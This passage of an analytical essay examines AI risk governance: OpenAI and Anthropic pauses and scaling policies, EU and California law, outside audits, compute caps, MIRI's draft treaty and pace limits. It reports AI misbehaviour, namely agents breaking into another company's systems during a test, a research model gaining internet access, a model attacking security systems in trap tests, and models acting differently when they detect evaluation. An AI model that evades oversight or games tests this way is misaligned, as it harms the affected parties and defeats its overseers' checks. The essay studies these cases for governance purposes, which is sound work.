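| By 20 July | Paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks | Its tests had not caught some of the model's failures |
| By 18 August | Paused some frontier training for two weeks | Its agents had broken into another company's systems during a test |
| 7 August | Paused work on Astra that fell short of stricter controls | It could not rule out a Critical rating |
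| September | Paused training of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| By 18 November | Held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a later version | It needed more time to meet its safety standards |

OpenAI says that the new security work was very expensive and delayed its research. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks.

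However, only the pause of 7 August clearly followed from a capability threshold. Three of the others came after something had gone wrong, when a careful company would stop even if it had no thresholds. These three pauses show that OpenAI was willing to give up some speed, but they are much weaker evidence of whether its framework works as a precaution. The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra may be better evidence, since OpenAI does not cite an accident as the reason.

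OpenAI also decided for itself when each pause should end. On 1 September it rated Astra Critical and announced in the same post that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It at first limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend it to people who defend computer systems. This is a sensible use of the time a threshold provides, because defenders can repair flaws before attackers have the same tools. But outsiders could not see what evidence would have led OpenAI to judge the safeguards insufficient.

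Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was also rewriting the framework itself. OpenAI wanted a broader approach that covered training as well as release, so the new rules may well be stricter. Still, a developer that can rewrite a rule in the month it first applies is like the self-torturer, who can always move his stopping point.

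### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was stricter in its first version, from 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, that version set out levels of ability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. This was close to strong precaution, with a fixed trigger and a drastic measure.

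Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports two reasons. A board member preferred flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast", and an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

A company that expects investors to tempt it has a reason to bind itself, as Ulysses did. But a less careful rival could take Anthropic's place during a pause, and Ulysses faced no such competition. As with maximin, the case for stopping is much stronger when the leading developers stop together. Anthropic's argument is therefore a reasonable objection to a pledge by one company, but also a good argument for a rule that covers all the leading developers.

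*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* raises a different complaint, that people may have relied on the old promise, and asks how much Anthropic benefited from their reactions to a commitment it later abandoned. Holden Karnofsky, who supported the change and was not at Anthropic when it made the promise, thinks specific commitments were a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. Even if he is right about the policy, the episode gives people less reason to rely on any company's next voluntary pledge.

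Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the trigger with a roadmap of safety goals, regular risk reports and external review. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes one goal, which was to develop an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in the company's public reward programme combined. Anthropic reported meeting this goal in October 2026, ahead of its January 2027 deadline. But it judged its own success, and missing the goal would not have stopped a training run.

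Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. The August Risk Report lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons among the recent changes. Some revision is unavoidable, since a threshold written in 2023 may describe the danger badly by 2026. People can tell whether a revision corrects the policy or weakens it only if the company publishes its reasons and someone independent checks them.

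The AI research threshold, which concerns AI that doubles the pace at which AI improves, shows how quickly the facts can change. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic did not yet believe AI was making its research twice as fast. On 9 November, Anthropic published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. The next day, it announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's explanation that it based this announcement on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

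Zinner points out that both statements can be true. Together they describe a practical version of the testing margin, because Anthropic acted on the trend without waiting for a model to cross the threshold. This approach is more precautionary about evidence than the original policy's reputation for strictness would suggest, but its measures are weaker, since crossing the threshold no longer commits Anthropic to a pause.

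When Anthropic's shares began trading later that month, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to pace training and release, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that the systems were safe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had read the prospectus to mean that the company would not slow frontier development on its own. Amodei could keep his promise and still match his rivals' pace as long as he remained confident. The promise therefore depends on what evidence would make him lose that confidence, which he did not specify.

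### What the law adds

A law can bind companies that are unwilling to make voluntary commitments. GovAI notes that AI companies' frameworks served as a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union.

Under the European Union's AI Act, as passed in 2024, officials presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Unless the developer shows that this presumption is wrong, it must test the model, including by simulating attacks, and assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

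The EU AI Act's training-compute trigger is clearly precautionary, because a large amount of compute is no evidence that a model has harmed anyone, and the developer has to argue that its model should not be covered. The measures that follow are milder, because a developer does not need the Commission's approval before it trains or releases a model. The Act therefore falls well short of the Wingspread Statement.

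California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025 leaves even more to the companies. Large developers must write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks. They may change it if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The law makes previously voluntary commitments binding but does not set how strict they must be, which gives companies a reason to commit to less.

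In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices match the Californian law and the European code of practice for general-purpose AI (OpenAI, 2026). The framework's risk assessments apply to models released to outsiders. They apply to internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight. Yet the break-in of July 2026 happened during a test, and the September incident involved a research model. A rule that applies only from release is too late for systems that can do damage before then.

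In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes that Congress pass legislation including risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside AI companies, and limits on the pace of development.

### Judging one's own case

Under most of these rules, the company that profits from a model also decides whether it is safe, and it has a strong incentive to decide quickly. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the previous quarter came from models less than six months old. Customers would presumably keep paying for older models for a while, but a company with those figures is not neutral about whether to delay a new one.

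Outsiders have begun to check Anthropic's work. Anthropic has given six external researchers the same access as employees, according to The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that METR questioned the methods of Anthropic's Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low. An independent reviewer should be able to respond this way, rejecting part of an argument while accepting its conclusion.

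Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, carried out a pilot review of OpenAI and found several weaknesses that the company then had to fix. One of them could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had repaired every weakness affecting the safeguards on its released products, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. The review was informative, but a complete check would have included that verification.

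The Korea Times article proposes mandatory audits modeled on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 American law that requires managers to assess their own financial controls and, at many public companies, an outside auditor to verify them. The comparison is useful, but it overstates how mature AI risk management is. Accountants have settled standards for a correct balance sheet, while Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of frontier AI. Auditors could still check facts that don't depend on such a consensus, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised and whether its monitoring covered every model.

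### What the tests miss

OpenAI's experience with the model for long tasks shows how tests ordinarily fail. The model was persistent, which gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions than the existing tests allowed for. Staff discovered the problem by using the model. OpenAI then withdrew it, built new tests from the failures it had seen, and restored limited access. Discovering the problem through use was acceptable because access was limited and OpenAI could end it.

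A harder problem is that a model may behave differently when it is being tested. According to The Korea Times, Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that Claude may alter its behaviour when it detects or infers an evaluation. Rat studies of a chemical such as saccharin may be a poor guide to its effects on people, but the chemical doesn't act differently because it is being tested.

In Kaivanto's model, an unreliable test has a small *d′*. If the most dangerous AI models are also the best at detecting tests, *d′* could be negative, meaning that harmful models score as safer than safe ones. A regulator who relied on the scores would then do worse than one who decided at random.

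After the July break-in, OpenAI built tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, and Astra never did. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI's new training worked, but Astra would have produced the same result if it had learned to recognise the trap. Its score is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it appears. Sol's score doesn't have this ambiguity, because a model trying to look safe would not have attacked the security systems.

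While tests remain unreliable, this asymmetry suggests treating a bad result as a good reason to stop, but a good result as only one part of a case for going ahead. That case should also include safeguards that would work even if the result were wrong. OpenAI follows this approach to some extent, since it monitors models during training and use, regardless of their test scores.

### What rivals gain from a pause

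Anthropic tells investors that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors without similar constraints. Amodei thinks halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the technology first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

The strength of this objection depends on the length of the pause. Hürriyet Daily News cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models, which anyone can download and modify, are about four months behind closed ones on average. OpenAI's two-week pause equals about a ninth of that lead, while a six-month pause would exceed it by two months. Fear of rivals is therefore a poor excuse for refusing a pause of a few weeks, but a serious argument against a long pause by a single company.

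The four-month lag also limits what any company's safeguards can achieve. A developer can withhold a dangerous ability from criminals, but within months they may be able to download a model from somebody else that has it. Withholding the ability reduces the danger permanently if the developer uses those months to help people repair vulnerable systems, but otherwise only delays it.

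## Ceilings on AI systems

A ceiling on AI would keep it below some level until people agreed to raise the limit. People can say roughly how much is enough for lobsters or greenhouse gases, but it is unclear whether they can do so for AI.

People can often say how much AI capability is enough for a single task. Once a hospital has a tool that reads X-rays as accurately as the images allow, a larger model adds almost nothing. But people also use AI for science, and nobody knows how much science is enough for a society. Even if each person's need for health is satiable, as Gough thinks, the need for medical research continues as long as people fall ill.

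The answer also depends on whether people want to limit the resources AI uses, the training compute behind each model, what models can do, or how fast they improve. A limit on one may do little about the others. A country could halve the electricity its data centres use and still train a very dangerous model. It could also freeze AI at today's level of ability while the number of users and the electricity consumed both tripled.

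### Electricity and hardware

Between 2010 and 2018, computation in the world's data centres grew by 550%, but their electricity use rose by only about 6%, to 205 terawatt-hours a year. Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues doubt that this can continue (*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*, 2025). Cooling and other overheads now add only about 10% to electricity use in the largest data centres, so there is little left to save there. Demand has also changed. People can watch only so many hours of video a day, but a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering, can often give a better answer by using more computation.

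Because of the rebound effect, more efficient chips may not reduce total electricity use. Google reported that it got over six times as much computing from each unit of electricity as five years earlier, yet its data centres used 27% more electricity in 2024 than the year before. If efficiency improved steadily, by about 43% a year, Google's computing grew by about 80% in 2024.

Somebody has to pay for AI reasoning, so Wiesner and colleagues go too far in calling demand for it "virtually unbounded". A company with a fixed electricity budget would respond to better chips by doing more computing with the same electricity. Total electricity use rises when budgets rise, and AI companies plan to spend a great deal. OpenAI's chief executive has described the goal of building a factory that produces a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week. The infrastructure produced in one year would use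 about 455 terawatt-hours annually if it ran constantly, more than twice what all data centres used in 2018.

Climate science has the same problem on a smaller scale. *Ambition or excess?* (Marsh Rossney, Lord and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 77 studies of fast statistical substitutes for detailed models of the land surface. Researchers overwhelmingly used the substitutes for analyses that would otherwise have been infeasible, and seldom to get the same results with less computing. Much of this extra work may be worth doing, but in interviews modellers also described runs longer than the science required and results that nobody used.

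*Digital sufficiency* means reducing the total resources and energy that digital technology requires, rather than the amount per task. In *Plateau That Never Comes*, Gujral, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) use this idea to place the burden of proof on anyone who wants more data centres, who should have to show that the expansion will reduce the total burden on the environment and on people's health. They would first ask whether a claimed saving concerns total use or only use per task. Google's sixfold improvement fails this test because it is only per task. They would also ask whether the saving includes chip factories and discarded hardware, whether the company spends it on more computing, whether the burden has merely moved elsewhere, and whether any binding limit keeps the total down.

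Taken literally, this standard would block almost any new data centre, including one for a hospital that has none. Gujral and colleagues soften it by ranking uses. When electricity or water is scarce, scientific and public-interest computing would come before speculative projects and products designed to hold people's attention. Wiesner and colleagues suggest reserving the most intensive reasoning for uses such as cancer research, rather than holiday planning or personalised advertising. This is Gough's distinction between necessities and luxuries, but it is harder to apply to AI than to flights, because someone may use the same subscription to plan a holiday and to understand a diagnosis.

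A limit on total electricity use would do little to prevent a dangerous model. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. A training run of 10²⁷ operations would then use about one terawatt-hour, or 0.5% of what data centres used in 2018. A country could easily fit that run into a strict energy budget by cutting back on other uses, such as advertising.

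### Two proposals for a compute cap

A limit on training compute addresses the danger more directly. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, drawing on the treaties against nuclear and chemical weapons. Two later proposals specify the compute limits and inspections in more detail.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, set out one proposal for a ceiling on AI systems in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Another comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026)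 explains the treaty's fifteen articles.

| | Aguirre | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 10²⁷ operations | 10²⁴, or 10²³ for further training of an existing model |
| Oversight begins | At 10²⁵, with registration | At 10²², with approval and monitoring |
| Running a model | At most 10²⁰ operations a second | Existing models may continue to run |
| Chips | Remote permission for fast clusters | Inspected facilities for any cluster larger than 16 H100 chips |
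| Who checks | Chip makers and national agencies, later an international agency | A joint technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors |

Aguirre would build most of the checks into the chips. A chip could connect only to chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. It could also stop working after a set number of operations until a remote "governor" sent a new permit. A chip's location is hard to fake because no signal travels faster than light. If a chip responds to a message within two milliseconds, it must be within 300 kilometres of the sender.

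Remote permission would apply to clusters that can perform at least 10¹⁸ operations a second, equivalent to about 1,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips. Such a cluster would need 116 days to reach the registration level of 10²⁵ operations and almost 32 years to reach the cap. Someone using a slower cluster could therefore not break the cap in secret in any reasonable time.

MIRI's draft relies more on people. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips from sales records, power use and whistleblower tips. Inspectors would then monitor how owners use the chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about two years at full speed to perform 10²⁴ operations. But sixty hidden clusters of that size would need 12 days if they could work together efficiently. The draft therefore also restricts research into training AI across scattered computers.

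Aguirre's cap was higher than any training run when he proposed it. MIRI's is a thousand times lower, and models such as DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, had already exceeded it. Nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous, so Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure, as Rockström and colleagues did for carbon dioxide. However, climate scientists had evidence about when ice sheets tipped in the past. For AI, the gap between the two proposals mostly reflects how much risk their supporters will accept and how much useful AI they would give up.

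Compute is a poor proxy for danger. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay, Aguirre describes it as a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. He would scrutinise an expert virology system more closely even if it had no other abilities. But inspectors can count compute before a model exists, while they can test the model's abilities only after training.

### How a fixed cap erodes

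Better software lets developers get the same ability from less compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of gpt-oss-20b, which scores substantially higher than the much older GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge, although both took the same amount of compute to train.

If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *g* every year, then after *t* years a cap of *C* allows as much ability as a cap of *C* × *g*ᵗ would have allowed at the start. To hold ability still, the cap has to fall to

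*C* / *g*ᵗ.

If efficiency triples each year, 10²⁷ operations will do the work of 2.7 × 10²⁸ after three years, so the cap would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10²⁵ operations.

| Yearly improvement | Aguirre's cap after three years, to hold ability still | Years until 10²⁴ operations can do what 10²⁷ can do now |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 10 |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 6.3 |
| 10 times | 10²⁴ | 3 |
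| 50 times | 8 × 10²¹ | 1.8 |

Scher and colleagues use the threefold figure, which comes from models released between 2012 and 2023 and covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a similar figure, 3.5. But MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes later stages of training, finds an improvement of 16 to 60 times a year. The Epoch AI article's best guess is about 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. At 10 times a year, Aguirre's cap would have to fall to MIRI's level within three years.

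The same erosion weakens inspections. With a threefold improvement each year, the cluster that inspectors have to find shrinks from 16 chips to five after one year and to less than one after three. After four years it is a fifth of a chip, about as powerful as an ordinary home computer.

A cap might, however, slow the algorithmic progress that weakens it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that many improvements help mainly at large scale. In one comparison described by Epoch AI, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If developers can't train larger models, they can't benefit from such improvements and may not discover them.

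This is a serious objection to the most pessimistic rows of the table, but the evidence for it is limited. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, and the largest gains are extrapolations to 10²³. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports too little data to test in detail whether progress depends on scale. Epoch AI also points out that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is probably easier to explain by better data. A compute cap would not stop people from collecting better data.

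A developer can also get around a compute ceiling by training a small model on the answers of a large one. One early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the compute. Aguirre would count the large model's training compute toward the small one's total. His rule is sensible, but it works only if inspectors can tell where the training data came from.

Aguirre would let an international agency lower the cap as software improves. MIRI's draft allows this too, and would also restrict research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Inspectors would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to stop software progress from eroding the cap. They note that progress can come in jumps. The transformer reduced the compute needed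 by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of progress at the threefold annual rate. An agency that revised its cap once a year could be far behind after such a jump.

Governments therefore face a choice between a cap that gains them a few years and a much more intrusive regime that might last. The cap may still be worthwhile, as long as they don't mistake it for a permanent solution.

### A ceiling on what AI can do

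The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Defining the ban by the capability itself avoids the problem of proxies.

Requiring consensus puts the burden of proof on developers, much as the European Union's glossary does for other uncertain harms. But "broad" consensus is hard to measure, and governments would need to specify whose agreement counts. Scher and colleagues suggest more detailed conditions for lifting the restrictions they propose. Researchers in AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend, would need years of success and agreement on which methods work. Lifting the restrictions would also require strong controls on misuse and a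 single development project under global monitoring.

A capability ban prevents researchers from studying the systems it forbids. If they can learn enough from weaker systems, the ban preserves the valuable option of deciding later. But if only superintelligence can reveal whether superintelligence is safe, they can't get that evidence under the ban, which makes it permanent in practice. The regulator with the beetle faced the same problem when only a release could reveal what the beetle ate, although she could release it on an island first.

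Inspectors also need to anticipate the forbidden capability. Abilities can emerge suddenly and models may behave differently in tests, so a ban on superintelligence would in practice need a conservative cap on something else. Scher and colleagues therefore propose limiting compute and stopping well before the danger.

Aguirre defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the combination of high autonomy, broad generality and expert-level intelligence. He would regulate a system more strictly the more of these properties it has.

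| Strong in | Before training | Before use |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing |
| One | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on the use |
| Two | Registration | Safety case and independent audits |
| All three | Approval of a safety plan | Safety case that guarantees a bound on the risk of major harm |

AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent in this sense but neither general nor autonomous, so Aguirre's scheme would not restrict its training. Developers of full AGI would also be liable for any harm it caused, even if they had been careful. This would give them a strong incentive to build something else, but no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions. Aguirre accepts that large risks need regulation as well as liability.

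The scheme fits what people fear better than a count of operations does, but its categories are vague. A medical assistant that answers patients' questions may be general and intelligent but passive. If a customer connects it to software that books tests and orders drugs, it becomes fairly autonomous without any new training.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

Amodei's proposal that Congress limit the pace of AI development would permit any level of ability, as long as AI did not reach it too quickly. Congress could limit the pace by restricting how fast companies increase their compute. In the model from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of task that AI can complete. If that length doubles every four months now, it would then double every eight. A company that tests its models every six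 months would need a safety margin of a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.8 to cover growth between tests.

The effect would be smaller if software kept improving at the same rate. Suppose compute grows fourfold a year and software improves threefold, for a combined twelvefold increase. If a rule limits compute growth to twofold, the combined increase is sixfold, and ability doubles about every five and a half months instead of every four.

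A pace limit can be set without knowing where the danger begins. It also helps with harms that depend on speed itself. If AI replaces translators over twenty years, many can retire or retrain, but if it replaces them in two, they need help at once. But AI still reaches the dangerous level eventually under a pace limit. As Bostrom's calculations show, a year's delay is worth something only if people use it to improve safety or to prepare. A pace limit therefore works best together with a capability threshold at which progress stops if the safeguards aren't ready.

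### The argument from unmet needs

Many people do not have enough health care, education or legal help, and AI could provide some of it cheaply. A ceiling on AI could therefore keep them below the floor. This objection is stronger than one about lost profits because it rests on the same principle as the ceiling.

A limit on the total resources used for AI does not have to hold back beneficial uses such as medical research. If medical research takes 10% of a country's computing and the government cuts the total by a third, research can keep the same amount of computing, or even double it, if other uses shrink. Without a limit, the extra computing may not benefit patients, since companies tend to serve the customers who pay most.

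Under a limit on each model, however, reallocating computing power doesn't help if only a forbidden model could find the cure. In *Engineering the future*, another chapter of his essay, Aguirre argues that people would lose little, because biologists and doctors with powerful but controllable tools could do most of the work. He concedes that curing all diseases would take longer and that "this is a real cost". But he argues that almost everyone would still get the benefits later if people waited, whereas a rushed launch could go wrong for everybody.

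"Almost everyone" leaves out those who die during the wait. Suppose a cap delays the cure for a disease that kills 500,000 people a year by five years, and 2.5 million people die as a result. That is about 0.03% of the world's population, so the cap saves more lives than it loses, on average, if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.03 percentage points. If the forbidden systems would have prevented all of the roughly 310 million deaths in those five years, the cap has to lower the risk by nearly four points. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for the cap. The objection from unmet needs is therefore strong only if the forbidden systems could do far more for patients than the permitted ones.

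Exceptions would reduce the loss further. MIRI's draft lets the technical body authorise specialised training for medical purposes. But an exception for medicine gives companies a reason to describe other projects as medical. False claims are dangerous because a model that designs drugs may also help to design poisons.

### If only some countries keep the ceiling

A ceiling that covers only careful developers may move the work elsewhere. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, they estimate that others would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

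How much it matters if activity moves abroad depends on the harm. If a country cuts its data centres' electricity use and 40% of the reduction reappears abroad, 60% of the benefit remains. A limit on superintelligence cannot partly succeed in this way if a single system outside the agreement could cause the catastrophe.

Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC makes them, and only ASML supplies the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC uses. If the countries where these companies operate joined a coalition to set a ceiling on AI systems, it could deny new chips to anyone who refused to join, as members of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty. This will become harder as more chips spread and other countries learn to make them.

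MIRI's draft treaty goes much further, recognising a right to limited cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence if sanctions fail. Scher and colleagues expect worried states to consider such attacks anyway, and the draft is meant to limit them. But attacking a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could itself cause a catastrophe, so it would be hard to reconcile with Steel's consistency test. The United States and China could each veto decisions against themselves, and any member could withdraw after a year's notice, so the treaty would last only as long as both countries believed they were safer inside it.

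### Would the ceiling remain if AI were safe?

The earlier test for an instrumental ceiling was whether it should remain if the harm disappeared. With AI systems, there are two kinds of harm to consider, so the test can distinguish between the proposals.

| Proposal | If AI were known to be safe | If computing did no environmental damage |
|---|---|---|
| Digital sufficiency | Remains | Loses most of its purpose |
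| Aguirre's compute cap | An agency could raise it | Remains |
| MIRI's treaty | Could end, once other social risks were under control | Remains |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Remains until the public agrees | Remains |
| Limit on pace | Needed only to give society time to adjust | Remains |

Only digital sufficiency is based on sufficiency in the ecological sense. It limits total use, puts needs before luxuries and would apply even to perfectly obedient AI. Its burden of proof comes from the precautionary principle, although people can measure much of the harm, such as electricity use, fairly well.

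The other proposals rest mainly on precaution. Aguirre explicitly appeals to a precautionary principle when he considers where to stop, because a widely used system is hard to withdraw and even an unreleased one may leak. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone can prove that the danger is real. Neither argument depends on people already having enough AI, so someone who wanted far more of it could support both caps until it was safe.

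The *Statement on Superintelligence* is a partial exception. Its requirement of public support would let people refuse even a safe superintelligence, for instance because they want to keep running their own affairs. But this requirement is based on consent, so people could also decide that they want more capable AI.

Aguirre comes closest to arguing that AI could already be good enough. He sees no need to build AI that people can't compete with, and he thinks that with superintelligence, humanity would no longer determine its own future, even if the AI treated people well. This argument resembles McKibben's objection to engineered children, and it would still apply if superintelligence were proven safe. But Aguirre allows that humanity may one day choose to go further, so his ceiling depends on who makes that decision and how much they understand at the time.
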